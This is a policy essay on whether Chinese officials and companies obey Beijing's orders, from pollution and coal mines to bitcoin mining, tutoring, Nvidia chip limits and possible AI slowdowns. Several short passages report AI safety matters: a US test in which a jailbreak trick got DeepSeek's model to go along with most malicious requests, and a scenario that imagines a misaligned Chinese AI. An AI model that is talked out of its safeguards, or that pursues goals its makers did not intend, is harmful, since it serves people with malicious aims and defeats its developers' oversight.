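Beijing has often ordered people to give up something profitable. There is good evidence of what followed five of these orders, which concerned air pollution, coal mine safety, bitcoin mining, school tutoring and the finance company Ant Group. The results ranged from complete obedience within a day to years of false reports.

### Air pollution

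In 2012 Beijing tightened its air quality standards, and soon declared a "war on pollution" with targets for cities. A mayor had good reason to miss his target and hide it, because factories brought growth and tax revenue. His own environmental bureau collected the pollution readings and sent them to Beijing, which didn't check them. The bureau could leave out the worst days or report lower numbers.

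Beijing then required cities to automate their monitoring stations. The first 74 cities had to finish by 1 January 2013, and two more groups followed in 2014. Readings went straight to the central government, and software raised an alert if those from nearby stations were inconsistent.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found the date of the switch for 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations. They compared readings from just before and after it, mainly for PM10 (particles no more than a tenth as wide as a human hair), and adjusted for weather and season. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, and there was no reason for pollution to change on that day, so a sudden jump in the readings would mean that the earlier figures were false.

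Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre when cities switched to automated monitoring, which is 35% of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from American consulates didn't change. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for their deadline to automate. This matters because a dishonest city that automated early might have picked a clean season to hide the jump.

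Greenstone and colleagues could test 74 cities individually, and found clear under-reporting in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities did it more. The share of officials later convicted of corruption did little to predict it, which suggests that ordinary officials cheated because of the targets. They seem to have falsified mainly PM10, which determined a city's official pollution score more than 90% of the time. Reported levels of sulphur dioxide, which rarely determined the score, showed no significant jump.

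*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) had earlier found similar signs in daily pollution figures from 2001 to 2010, when cities wanted as many "blue-sky days" as possible. About half the cities reported suspicious PM10 levels around the cut-off for such a day.

China's air then became much cleaner, with fine-particle pollution falling by about 40% in the decade after 2013, according to satellite-based estimates from the University of Chicago. Accurate readings helped because the central government could see which cities to press, but it also closed factories and replaced coal boilers.

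Some officials tampered with the air-quality monitors instead. In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, they interfered with the six national stations about a hundred times between April 2017 and March 2018, and a court jailed the city's former environment chief for two years. Beijing could catch them because it knew where its own monitors were. It would have the same advantage with meters in AI data centres, but only in those it knew about.

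### Coal mines under local control

A coal mine makes more money if its managers ignore safety warnings. Gas had been above the permitted level for 22 hours before one explosion killed 32 miners in Henan province. Safety rules therefore depend on supervisors willing to stop production.

In March 1998 Beijing handed its largest state coal mines, which were losing money, to the provinces. The provinces then both received the mines' taxes and supervised their safety. In February 2001 Beijing created a national agency and took safety supervision back. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie 2017) used these two changes to test whether local control encouraged the kind of collusion Tirole's model describes.

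Jia and Nie found that death rates in coal mines were higher under provincial control. An earlier draft of their paper, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. The average was about 2.5 deaths per million tonnes of coal, and provincial control raised the rate by about half that amount.

The draft also looks at the vice-governor in charge of safety in each province. One born in the province would probably know more of the mine managers and find it easier to trust them with a secret deal. The death rate was about twice as high under native vice-governors during the years of provincial control, but no higher before 1998 or after 2001. Natives might have cared more about local miners or been better at hiding deaths, but either would have lowered their recorded death rates.

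The data include only 22 provinces and three years of local control, so a few bad accidents could affect the result. Jia and Nie dropped the most extreme value, from Zhejiang in 1998, and still found the same pattern. The study is good evidence that an official who profits from a company will protect it, though it doesn't measure the secret deals.

In late 1998 Beijing also ordered about 25,800 small coal mines to close, many of which earned money for townships and villages. Official statistics showed coal output falling to about 1 billion tonnes in 2000. Statisticians later raised that figure by at least 30%, because many officially closed mines were still producing coal.

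Safety did eventually improve. Official coal mine deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to 225 in 2020. These figures are somewhat suspect, because the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that after Beijing began giving provinces annual "death ceilings", reported deaths tended to end up just below the ceiling. But hiding a few deaths can't account for a fall of about 97%. The number of mines had also dropped from more than 80,000 in the late 1990s to fewer than 5,000, so inspectors had far fewer to watch.

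### The ban on bitcoin mining

Of the five cases, Bitcoin mining is physically the closest to AI development, because both need specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Miners' computers compete to solve a puzzle, and the winners receive new coins. On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee under Vice Premier Liu He called for a crackdown. In June, Sichuan province gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mining projects.

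Disobeying the order became more profitable as other bitcoin miners obeyed it, as also happens in the compliance model's hardest cases. The bitcoin network issues a nearly fixed number of coins, about 900 a day in 2021, no matter how many machines are running. If half the machines shut down, each remaining one soon earns about twice as many coins.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where bitcoin miners are from the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, groups that share their winnings. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that China's share of the world's mining power was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Later figures come from the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) and, for 2026, from a mining-services firm's estimate in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*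 (2026).

| Date | China's estimated share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% |

Mining in China never actually fell to zero. Miners can hide their location by connecting through a foreign server, and the Cambridge researchers think many did so until the panic passed. A rough calculation from their figures supports this. Between August and September 2021, China's reported mining power rose from zero to about 30 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), but the world total rose by only about 16. Unless miners elsewhere switched off a lot of machines that month, nearly half of the Chinese power that appeared in September must already have been running in August under false addresses.

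Still, many miners stopped or left. The network's total computing power, which false addresses can't affect, hit a low on 27 June and didn't recover until December. Those who stayed used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

As of March 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* still ended in January 2022, so the only recent figure comes from the mining-services firm, whose method may differ. The firm puts China third, behind the United States and Russia, with about 115 exahashes per second. That is nearly as much as the world had in August 2021, though today's machines are far more powerful. Philpot attributes China's 8% fall over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang, where authorities were still finding hidden mines five years after the ban.

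Local officials had helped cryptocurrency miners for years before the crackdown. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, supported a company whose mining machines used about a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. The company presented itself as a big-data business, and Xiao had officials alter the city's electricity statistics to hide the mining. In 2023 a court jailed him for life for bribery and abuse of power. A city could try to hide AI training in the same way, with the advantage that cities are now expected to have data centres.

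A bitcoin miner with a hundred small sites earns about as much as one with a single large site of the same total power. Splitting up a large AI training run is harder because its chips constantly exchange data. Small experiments and finished models are easier to spread across many sites, so the bitcoin ban is a better guide to how an order against them would fare.

### Tutoring goes underground

On 24 July 2021 the central Party and government offices issued the "double reduction" policy, which banned companies from teaching school subjects for profit to children in the nine years of compulsory education. According to Cornell Policy Review's *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*, the policy was meant to cut homework and tutoring and improve after-school services.

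As word of the policy spread on 23 July, shares in TAL Education fell by about 70% in New York, and New Oriental's fell by more than half. New Oriental later dismissed 60,000 people and spent nearly 20 billion yuan on refunds, severance pay and cancelled leases. By the education ministry's count, the number of tutoring centres teaching school subjects fell by 92% within about seven months, from 124,000 to fewer than 10,000.

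The damage spread well beyond these companies. VoxChina's *The Economic Toll of China’s Tutoring Ban* puts the loss at more than 3 million job openings in four months and at least 11 billion yuan of value-added tax over 18 months. Beijing accepted these large losses, which suggests that the leadership will sometimes sacrifice growth when it cares enough about another goal.

But the ministry counted registered businesses, which left out a former employee teaching three children in a flat. Parents still wanted lessons because a place at a good school depends on beating other children in exams. A family that kept its tutor while others gave theirs up gained a bigger advantage than before. The price finance executive Zoe Pan paid for her son's lessons rose from 300 yuan an hour to 450 by 2024 (Aw 2024, *High Stakes, High Cost*), partly because her tutor now risked being caught.

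Researchers disagree about whether tutoring declined. A household survey found that participation fell overall, but that rich families kept expensive underground tutors (Caixin Global, *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds*, 2024). But Liu, Meng and colleagues concluded that the Double Reduction policy increased both enrolment in private tutoring and household spending on it (*Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, 2026).

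The two findings may be compatible. The first describes a change over time, while Liu and colleagues used an index of how strictly the policy was enforced to compare changes between groups of households. Tutoring could therefore have fallen nationally while falling less, or even rising, where enforcement was strict. The survey also relies on parents to admit to something illegal, which would make tutoring look rarer than it is.

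The policy did change children's lives. Ding, Lei and colleagues found in *When the Load Lightens* that the share of adolescents with symptoms serious enough to suggest depression fell by 2.2 percentage points, though lighter homework could explain this as well as less tutoring could. The order wiped out a listed industry within months, but five years later it was still unclear whether children were getting less private teaching.

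### Ant Group and the companies that followed

Ant Group, the finance company that Jack Ma built out of Alibaba's payment service, planned to sell about $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October Ma gave a speech in Shanghai mocking the regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale.

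Ant had $34 billion to gain by disobeying, but it couldn't list its shares without a stock exchange. In the compliance model's terms, the chance of detection was 100%, and the gain disappeared as soon as Ant lost permission to list.

Regulators then turned to other internet companies. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. That October it fined the food-delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for similar conduct. The Cyberspace Administration of China began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York, had its apps removed from Chinese app stores, and fined it 8 billion yuan in 2022. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

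None of these companies publicly resisted. But as with Manus and ByteDance, officials could easily check whether they had obeyed, since merchants could tell them whether Alibaba still forbade selling elsewhere.

### Campaigns and inspection teams

Much of this enforcement came in campaigns, which are short, intense drives. Between campaigns, enforcement is laxer and local inspectors tend to side with their mayor over Beijing. During a campaign, the leadership makes one problem urgent, sets a deadline and creates a special task force. For a few months, ignoring the problem is riskier for an official than offending a local company.

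Campaigns work quickly, but their effects often fade. For the APEC summit in Beijing in November 2014, officials closed thousands of factories in the region and took half the city's cars off the road. The sky cleared, and people called its colour "APEC blue". The smog returned soon after the leaders left.

Suppose inspectors catch 60% of violators during a three-month campaign and 5% in the other nine months. A company that always breaks the rule faces an average risk of being caught of about 19%, but one that complies during the campaign and breaks the rule afterwards faces only 5%. A factory can do this by closing for three months, and an AI company can do it by saving a half-trained model and resuming training from the same point later.

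Beijing uses central inspection teams to get round local officials. Environmental inspections began with a trial in Hebei province at the turn of 2016 and had covered every mainland province by the end of 2017. A senior official, often a recently retired minister, leads each team. The team stays for about a month, takes complaints from the public, questions provincial leaders and passes its findings to the Party bodies that decide promotions. In the first round the teams received about 135,000 complaints, and the authorities disciplined more than 18,000 officials.

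Such a team is strong because it has no stake in the local economy, but it usually leaves after a few weeks. Inspectors began making second visits in 2018 and found places that had pretended to fix problems. In some towns, officials who feared a bad report ordered every business to close until the inspectors left.

One inspection is especially relevant to whether officials obey Xi himself. From 2014 he sent written instructions about illegal luxury villas in the Qinling mountains, near Xi'an in Shaanxi province. Local officials reported that there were 202 villas and that they had dealt with them. In July 2018, after issuing six instructions in about four years, Xi sent a team led by a deputy head of the Party's discipline commission, which found 1,194. Crews demolished nearly all of them within months.

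Shaanxi officials were able to mislead Xi Jinping, China's most powerful leader in decades, for four years about villas that stood on open hillsides, because the reports he received came from people who had allowed the building. Official media told this story to warn other officials, so they had reason to stress Xi's persistence and the province's guilt. Even in their version, his personal order achieved little until someone from outside Shaanxi counted the villas.

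### When officials obey too much

Officials can also fail by doing far more than the centre wanted. A Chinese phrase for this is *cengceng jiama*, "adding weight at every layer". Suppose Beijing asks for a 20% cut, and the province, city and county each raise the target by a fifth to be safe. The county's target is then nearly 35%. Each official is acting sensibly, because his superiors are more likely to punish him for missing a target than for exceeding it.

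In 2017 Beijing wanted northern towns to replace coal heating with gas or electricity. Some officials in Hebei banned coal before the gas had arrived, and pupils at several village schools had lessons outside in the sun because their classrooms were colder. In December the environment ministry had to tell local governments to let people burn coal where no alternative was ready. In July 2021 the Politburo criticised "campaign-style" carbon reduction after local governments had rushed to restrict industry in the name of Xi's climate goals.

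The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation regularly swings between laxity and harshness. The top leaders delegate to agencies, which watch for signs of what the leaders want. While the leaders want growth, the agencies go easy on business. Problems build up, partly because nobody wants to report bad news to their superiors. When the leaders signal that they are angry, the agencies rush to act, to show loyalty and to gain power over a rich industry. Courts do little to restrain them. Once share prices fall and growth suffers, the leaders send a new signal and the agencies retreat.

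The campaign against internet companies fits this well. For years the competition authority had largely ignored the companies' failures to report mergers. After November 2020 it began punishing those failures in batches, while other agencies pursued the same companies over data, finance and video games. Investors sold so heavily that Liu He promised in March 2022 to finish the "rectification" of the platforms soon and make policy more predictable. By July 2023, when Ant received a final fine of about 7 billion yuan, Premier Li Qiang was asking platform companies to help revive the economy.

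Something similar happened on a smaller scale in December 2023, when the agency that regulates video games published draft limits on players' spending and the two largest games companies lost nearly $80 billion in value. Within weeks, a senior official responsible for the industry had lost his post and the draft had disappeared from the agency's website.

Xi may have intended some of what looks like excess. He had political reasons to weaken powerful founders, and a milder campaign might not have done it. Regulators in democracies also tend to be lax in booms and strict after scandals. But Liu's promise and the withdrawn games rules are hard to explain if the leadership had wanted all the damage. Policy swings may also widen as Beijing leaves local governments less freedom to test a policy before it goes national, a change that VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy* describes.

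For AI, too much obedience could end a slowdown early. Suppose Beijing ordered a halt to training a few very large models, and frightened city officials responded by shutting off data centres that also served hospitals and factories. The damage would appear within days, while the accident the order was meant to prevent might never have happened. Opponents of the order would have a strong reason to ask Beijing to withdraw it, and Beijing might end the useful halt on training along with the shutdowns.

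### What did the obeyed orders have in common?

| Order | Whom officials had to control | How visible was the activity? | Measure that violators couldn't easily fake | Attention from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Hundreds of cities | Very | Automatic monitors, after 2012 | Sustained for years |
| Coal mine safety | Over 80,000 mines, later under 5,000 | Mostly hidden, apart from big disasters | Weak at first | Uneven, then sustained after 2001 |
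| Bitcoin mining | Large farms and many small sites | Large farms only | The network's total power, though not its location | Intense in 2021, then occasional |
| Tutoring | 124,000 centres and countless private tutors | Companies and classrooms only | None for private lessons | Intense at first |
| Ant Group's share sale | One company | Completely | The stock exchange | Intense |

Orders worked best when they applied to a few large targets whose activity outsiders could see, when the targets didn't control the measure of compliance, and when leaders kept paying attention. The five cases suggest this pattern but differ in too many ways to prove it. They are also famous cases rather than a random sample of Beijing's orders, since an order that everybody quietly ignored or obeyed would be less likely to be studied.

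Comparisons within a case are more convincing because the industry stays the same and fewer other things change. The pollution readings jumped when the same instruments began reporting directly to Beijing, which is strong evidence that independent measurement matters. The tutoring ban destroyed listed companies while individual tutors carried on, so the size and visibility of the target probably mattered. The bitcoin ban had a similar split between large farms and small sites. Enforcement also requires a supervisor who doesn't profit from the violation, according to the coal study.

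The evidence that sustained attention from the leadership helps is weaker. China's air improved over a decade in which the leadership kept pressing for cleaner air, but technology and the economy changed too. The Qinling villas suggest that attention isn't enough without independent information, since Xi kept asking about them and receiving false answers.

Penalties seem to explain less about compliance than one might expect. Bitcoin miners risked losing their machines, and Xiao Yi was sentenced to life in prison, yet mining continued. Ant obeyed before it was fined. The main difference was that the exchange could stop Ant's share sale without first having to find hidden operations.

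Frontier AI has few large developers, so it would resemble the Ant case, and the biggest data centres are about as hard to hide as a large bitcoin farm. But Beijing has no instrument that detects research the way monitors detect air pollution, and the danger would last much longer than any campaign has. Leaders could see smog from their windows and count dead miners, which helped keep their attention on both problems for years, but if an AI slowdown worked, they would have no comparable reminder of why they had ordered it.

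## Have Chinese AI companies obeyed Beijing's orders so far?

Beijing has not told AI companies to do less research, but since 2025 it has told them to give up other things they wanted, including American chips, foreign buyers and trips abroad. The leading companies have mostly complied. The most burdensome order told them not to buy Nvidia's chips, but they could still rent similar chips in other countries.

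### The Nvidia orders

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. The US government doesn't let it sell its best chips to China, so Nvidia has made weaker versions for Chinese customers. In April 2025 Washington banned sales of one of these, the H20, then allowed them again about three months later. By then Beijing no longer wanted its companies to buy the H20 and claimed that Chinese chips performed just as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*.

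In September 2025 the CAC, the internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) notes that the Financial Times, which first reported the order, later removed a reference to "all" Nvidia AI chips, so the ban was probably narrower than the first headlines suggested.

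In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has about six times the performance of the H20. Chinese companies ordered more than two million, far more than Nvidia had in stock. Beijing told the companies to pause their orders while it decided on terms, and in January customs authorities told agents that H200s could not enter the country. Within weeks, officials let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 in total, according to Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*.

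By mid-May none of the H200 chips had arrived, and both governments were responsible. Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but required them to show that they had adequate security and would keep the chips away from the military. It also wanted the chips to pass through the United States so that it could collect 25% of the revenue. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports that Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with the chips on the way.

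In July Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s after all, if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000, less than half of what officials had reportedly approved in January. The Information first reported this, and The Straits Times summarised the report in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

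The first sizeable shipments came in the summer, and by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, the Financial Times found. Washington would have let each buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Officials allowed shipments to Hong Kong, which has too few data centres to take many. So the mainland had received about 1% of the two million chips that companies had ordered.

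In late September the industry ministry (MIIT) asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many RTX Pro 5500s they planned to buy. The RTX Pro 5500 is a newer workstation chip that some executives expected to escape the American restrictions. The ministry told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases, according to The Information's report, which Reuters could not immediately verify (AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026)).

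Companies responded within weeks. By 20 October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the chips for over $35 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put total orders at $70 billion. Nvidia had never planned to make that many and expected to deliver only tens of thousands over the next few months.

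Beijing has published none of these orders. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times or The Information, and the numbers don't always agree. But some independent evidence supports the claim that few H200s got through. Nvidia's finance chief said in May that the chip had earned the company nothing in China. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

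### What did the companies do instead?

None of these reports describes a leading company bringing in H200s against Beijing's instructions. The companies had a lot to gain from doing so, because Chinese chips still lagged far behind. But a company that disobeyed would almost certainly have been caught, because an H200 has to get past Chinese customs, and both Nvidia and the American licensing office know who bought it.

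The companies kept asking for chips, though. They ordered chips they had no permission to import, and others sought approval once officials had approved the first three buyers. People in the industry told the Financial Times that they hoped the central government would gradually relax the limits, according to the Hong Kong site now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. There is little direct evidence of what companies told officials in private, but from July each buyer had to justify its request, which gave it a formal opportunity to argue for more.

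Chinese AI companies also rented computing power in foreign data centres, most of them in Southeast Asia. A developer in Beijing could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China, and download the result. ChinaTechNews.com's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, calls this a "crucial workaround" for companies training their best models.

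The companies mainly worked around American law. Beijing wanted to protect China's chipmakers from Nvidia and feared that American chips could be a security risk. Neither aim required companies to do less AI training. Officials told ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, so computing abroad was consistent with what Beijing had asked for.

Smuggling is harder to interpret. A researcher interviewed by Bloomberg estimated that China's domestic AI computing power comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips and chips brought in by evading the rules. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) makes clear that the estimate is uncertain, especially for smuggling. If it is even roughly right, people broke the law on a very large scale, but again the law was mostly American. Smuggling seems to have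 peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, before the CAC's September order, and Beijing had little reason to stop it.

The chip smuggling still suggests that people could evade an order to slow AI. Washington had strong penalties and the help of several allies, yet perhaps a third of China's AI computing power came from chips smuggled past it. Beijing would have far better access to the buildings where the chips are, but some of the people it would be dealing with have practice in hiding chips.

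### The American limits of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent AI chips in overseas data centres. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must check whether anyone in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, owns or controls their customers. Sellers also need new licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify who is using the chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

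The rule took effect on 19 November, and reports of delays followed within days. Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without computing power from abroad, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent said that month that its next model would be late, and its president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

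Some of the delay probably has other causes. Chinese developers were short of chips long before November, and a company that is behind schedule has a reason to blame Washington. Their budget changes are more convincing evidence because they cost money. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving as much as half of its Nvidia budget, including rental payments, to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba said it would train its next model on Chinese-made chips. But Chinese chip factories can't keep up with demand, and ChinaTechNews.com reports that Chinese cloud companies will probably slow their total AI investment.

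For more than a year Beijing told companies not to import certain Nvidia chips, but they still released new models every few months. When Washington moved to restrict the chips they were renting, some of the same companies said almost immediately that their next models would be delayed. A limit on computing power seems able to slow frontier developers, provided it also covers substitutes such as rented chips.

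### Obedience, evasion or a bargain?

Companies' responses to Beijing's chip orders look most like bargaining. They waited and kept asking for permission to import H200s, while officials let in a few at a time. Obedience would have meant cancelling their purchases and switching to Chinese chips, as Beijing wanted. Evasion would have meant bringing large numbers of H200s into the mainland without permission, and there is no sign of that. Reuters reported that Beijing had discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before they could import foreign ones, which would be an explicit bargain.

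Soaring demand for computing power helped persuade Beijing to allow some Nvidia H200 chips in July, according to The Information. *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

Officials may also have relaxed the order because of something Washington did, regardless of what the companies said. Tom's Hardware suggested in January that Beijing might be refusing the H200 to win concessions from Washington, with Trump expected in Beijing that spring. Beijing gave no public reasons, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

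The $70 billion of orders may also overstate how many chips the companies could use. A company that wants 100,000 chips and expects Nvidia to deliver a tenth of what each customer orders will order a million. Still, the orders suggest that a year of official discouragement had done little to reduce demand.

Several official bodies were also involved in these orders. The CAC cancelled purchases in 2025, customs refused them in January 2026, by August they needed approval from the planning commission (NDRC), and in September MIIT was collecting requests. Since these bodies want different things from AI, a company that got a strict answer from one had some reason to wait for a different answer from another.

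Beijing could give way without abandoning its goal because it and the companies both wanted Chinese AI to advance. They disagreed about whose chips to use. But an order to slow AI would target the training itself, and an exemption for 10,000 chips could be enough to train the model that the order was meant to prevent.

### Registration and content tests

Companies obey the rules on chatbots more fully. A company must assess the safety of any publicly available service that could influence opinion before registering it. By the end of 2025 the CAC had registered more than 700 services, about twice as many as in March.

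TC260, the standards committee with ties to the CAC, set out the tests in 2024. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 content risks, which range from inciting people against the state to discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. The 5% limit addresses the problem of officials and companies obeying too much, because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

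The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested how far these rules had shaped the models by putting 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. In their results, published in 2026, DeepSeek's and Baidu's models each refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%.

Smaller companies have been less careful. In the first phase of a campaign in 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including apps and agents, which is several times the number of registered services. This pattern resembles what happened in tutoring, where the large companies obeyed at once and officials had to pursue the small providers.

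This record shows that large developers can build expensive safeguards into their models when ordered to. But they have little to gain by breaking rules that officials can check so easily, so the record doesn't show that they would give up something they valued as much as a better model.

Chinese AI companies also seem to work hardest on what officials measure. A model can apparently restrict answers about Tiananmen and still help a criminal. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre belongs to a rival government and may be biased against DeepSeek, but the gap is very wide.

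Other companies can also remove a model's political censorship once its developer publishes the weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions Beijing forbids. DeepSeek had broken no Chinese rule by publishing R1, but Beijing could not recall the copies that others had downloaded.

### People, companies and technology at the border

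The limits on researchers' travel began as advice. Early in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The requirement to ask permission, and its extension to some executives' families, came later. A researcher with an offer from a foreign laboratory could gain a great deal by ignoring the rule, but officials could stop him at passport control. The reports don't describe violations, so it's hard to know how many people have tried to get around the restrictions.

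Manus is a more complicated case, because its founders had already moved the company to Singapore and sold it to Meta when Beijing ordered the sale undone. They may have hoped that Chinese regulators couldn't reach a Singapore company. The order succeeded despite the money at stake, but it only changed who owned the company. It couldn't take back anything useful that Meta's engineers may have learned from Manus in the months before. An order to undo research would have the same problem.

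The newest restrictions, which China's commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026, are still a draft. They would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but leaves foreigners free to use them through a website or app. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

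It is too early to say whether they are doing so. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, which could encourage companies to publish models they might otherwise have sold. Publishing those models would help Beijing spread Chinese AI, as it wants to, but would make any later attempt to restrain the technology harder.

### From chips to research

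The orders differ in what a company could gain by disobeying, and in how easily officials could check.

| Order | Gain from disobeying | Where officials can check | What companies can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't import certain Nvidia chips | Very large | Customs | Use Chinese chips, and rent foreign ones where American rules allow |
| Register and test public chatbots | Small for large developers | The chatbot itself | Use unregistered models inside the company |
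| Ask before travelling abroad | Large for some researchers | The border | Work with foreign colleagues online |
| Undo the sale of Manus | Over $2 billion | Ownership records | Keep what each side has learned |
| Register technology exports | Varies by product | Contracts and shipments, but not every file transfer | Sell access online |

Companies obeyed even when they stood to gain a lot by disobeying, if officials controlled a step they couldn't avoid. A developer trying a new training method on chips it already owns faces no such step, because it needs no licence and moves nothing across a border. The content rules come closest to supervising developers' work, but they apply when a model reaches the public.

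Beijing could use its existing approval process for chip purchases to check part of this work. Since July, companies have had to tell officials how many H200s they want and for what purpose, and the NDRC has had to approve the purchases. Officials could refuse chips to a company that planned to train a larger model, or allow them only for answering customers' questions. They would still have to make sure that the company used the chips as promised. The process also wouldn't cover chips that companies had bought earlier, or unrecorded chips that had been smuggled in.

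Renting computing power abroad would leave a bigger gap in enforcement, because Beijing can send inspectors into any building in Hangzhou but not into a data centre in Malaysia. A company ordered to stop a training run at home might continue it there, and the bill could look much like the bill for running a chatbot. Beijing could demand the company's contracts and question its engineers, but it would depend on the company or a foreign operator to report accurately how the chips were being used.

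The American rule of November could therefore make a Chinese slowdown easier to enforce, though Washington didn't design it for that. It gives Chinese companies a reason to move their training back to China and run it on Chinese chips, and Beijing controls both the chip factories and the electricity. The effect depends on how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were waiting to find out before deciding how much of their budgets to move. Xi is due to visit the United States in December. If the two governments relaxed the rule as part of a trade deal, some of the training would probably go back to Southeast Asia, where Beijing can't inspect it.

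## Would one merged national AI project be easier to slow than many rivals?

A ruler who couldn't get eight companies to slow down might try merging them. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, China does this during 2026, though to go faster. The Chinese leader sees that the country is falling behind for lack of compute. He has the best researchers join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and share their data and methods. All the new AI chips that China makes or smuggles in go to a "Centralized Development Zone" beside a nuclear power station. The zone ends up with about 10% of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as one leading American company.

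In *AI 2027*, merging its AI projects doesn't make China careful. China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and even in the happier of the scenario's two endings, its AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend. In that ending the United States combines its leading projects too, but it also brings in outside researchers and switches to a design that lets people follow the AI's reasoning. The scenario is a story, so it can't prove that merging fails, but it treats merging and slowing down as separate decisions, which seems right.

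### Has China merged its developers?

No such merger had happened by December 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, might appear. In its account Z.ai builds the model, but it adds that the real one could come from Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen or any other developer. In one of its scenarios, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumours, so nobody can completely rule out a secret project. But the companies don't behave as if the state will soon allocate the chips. Large technology firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300s directly instead of through intermediaries, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

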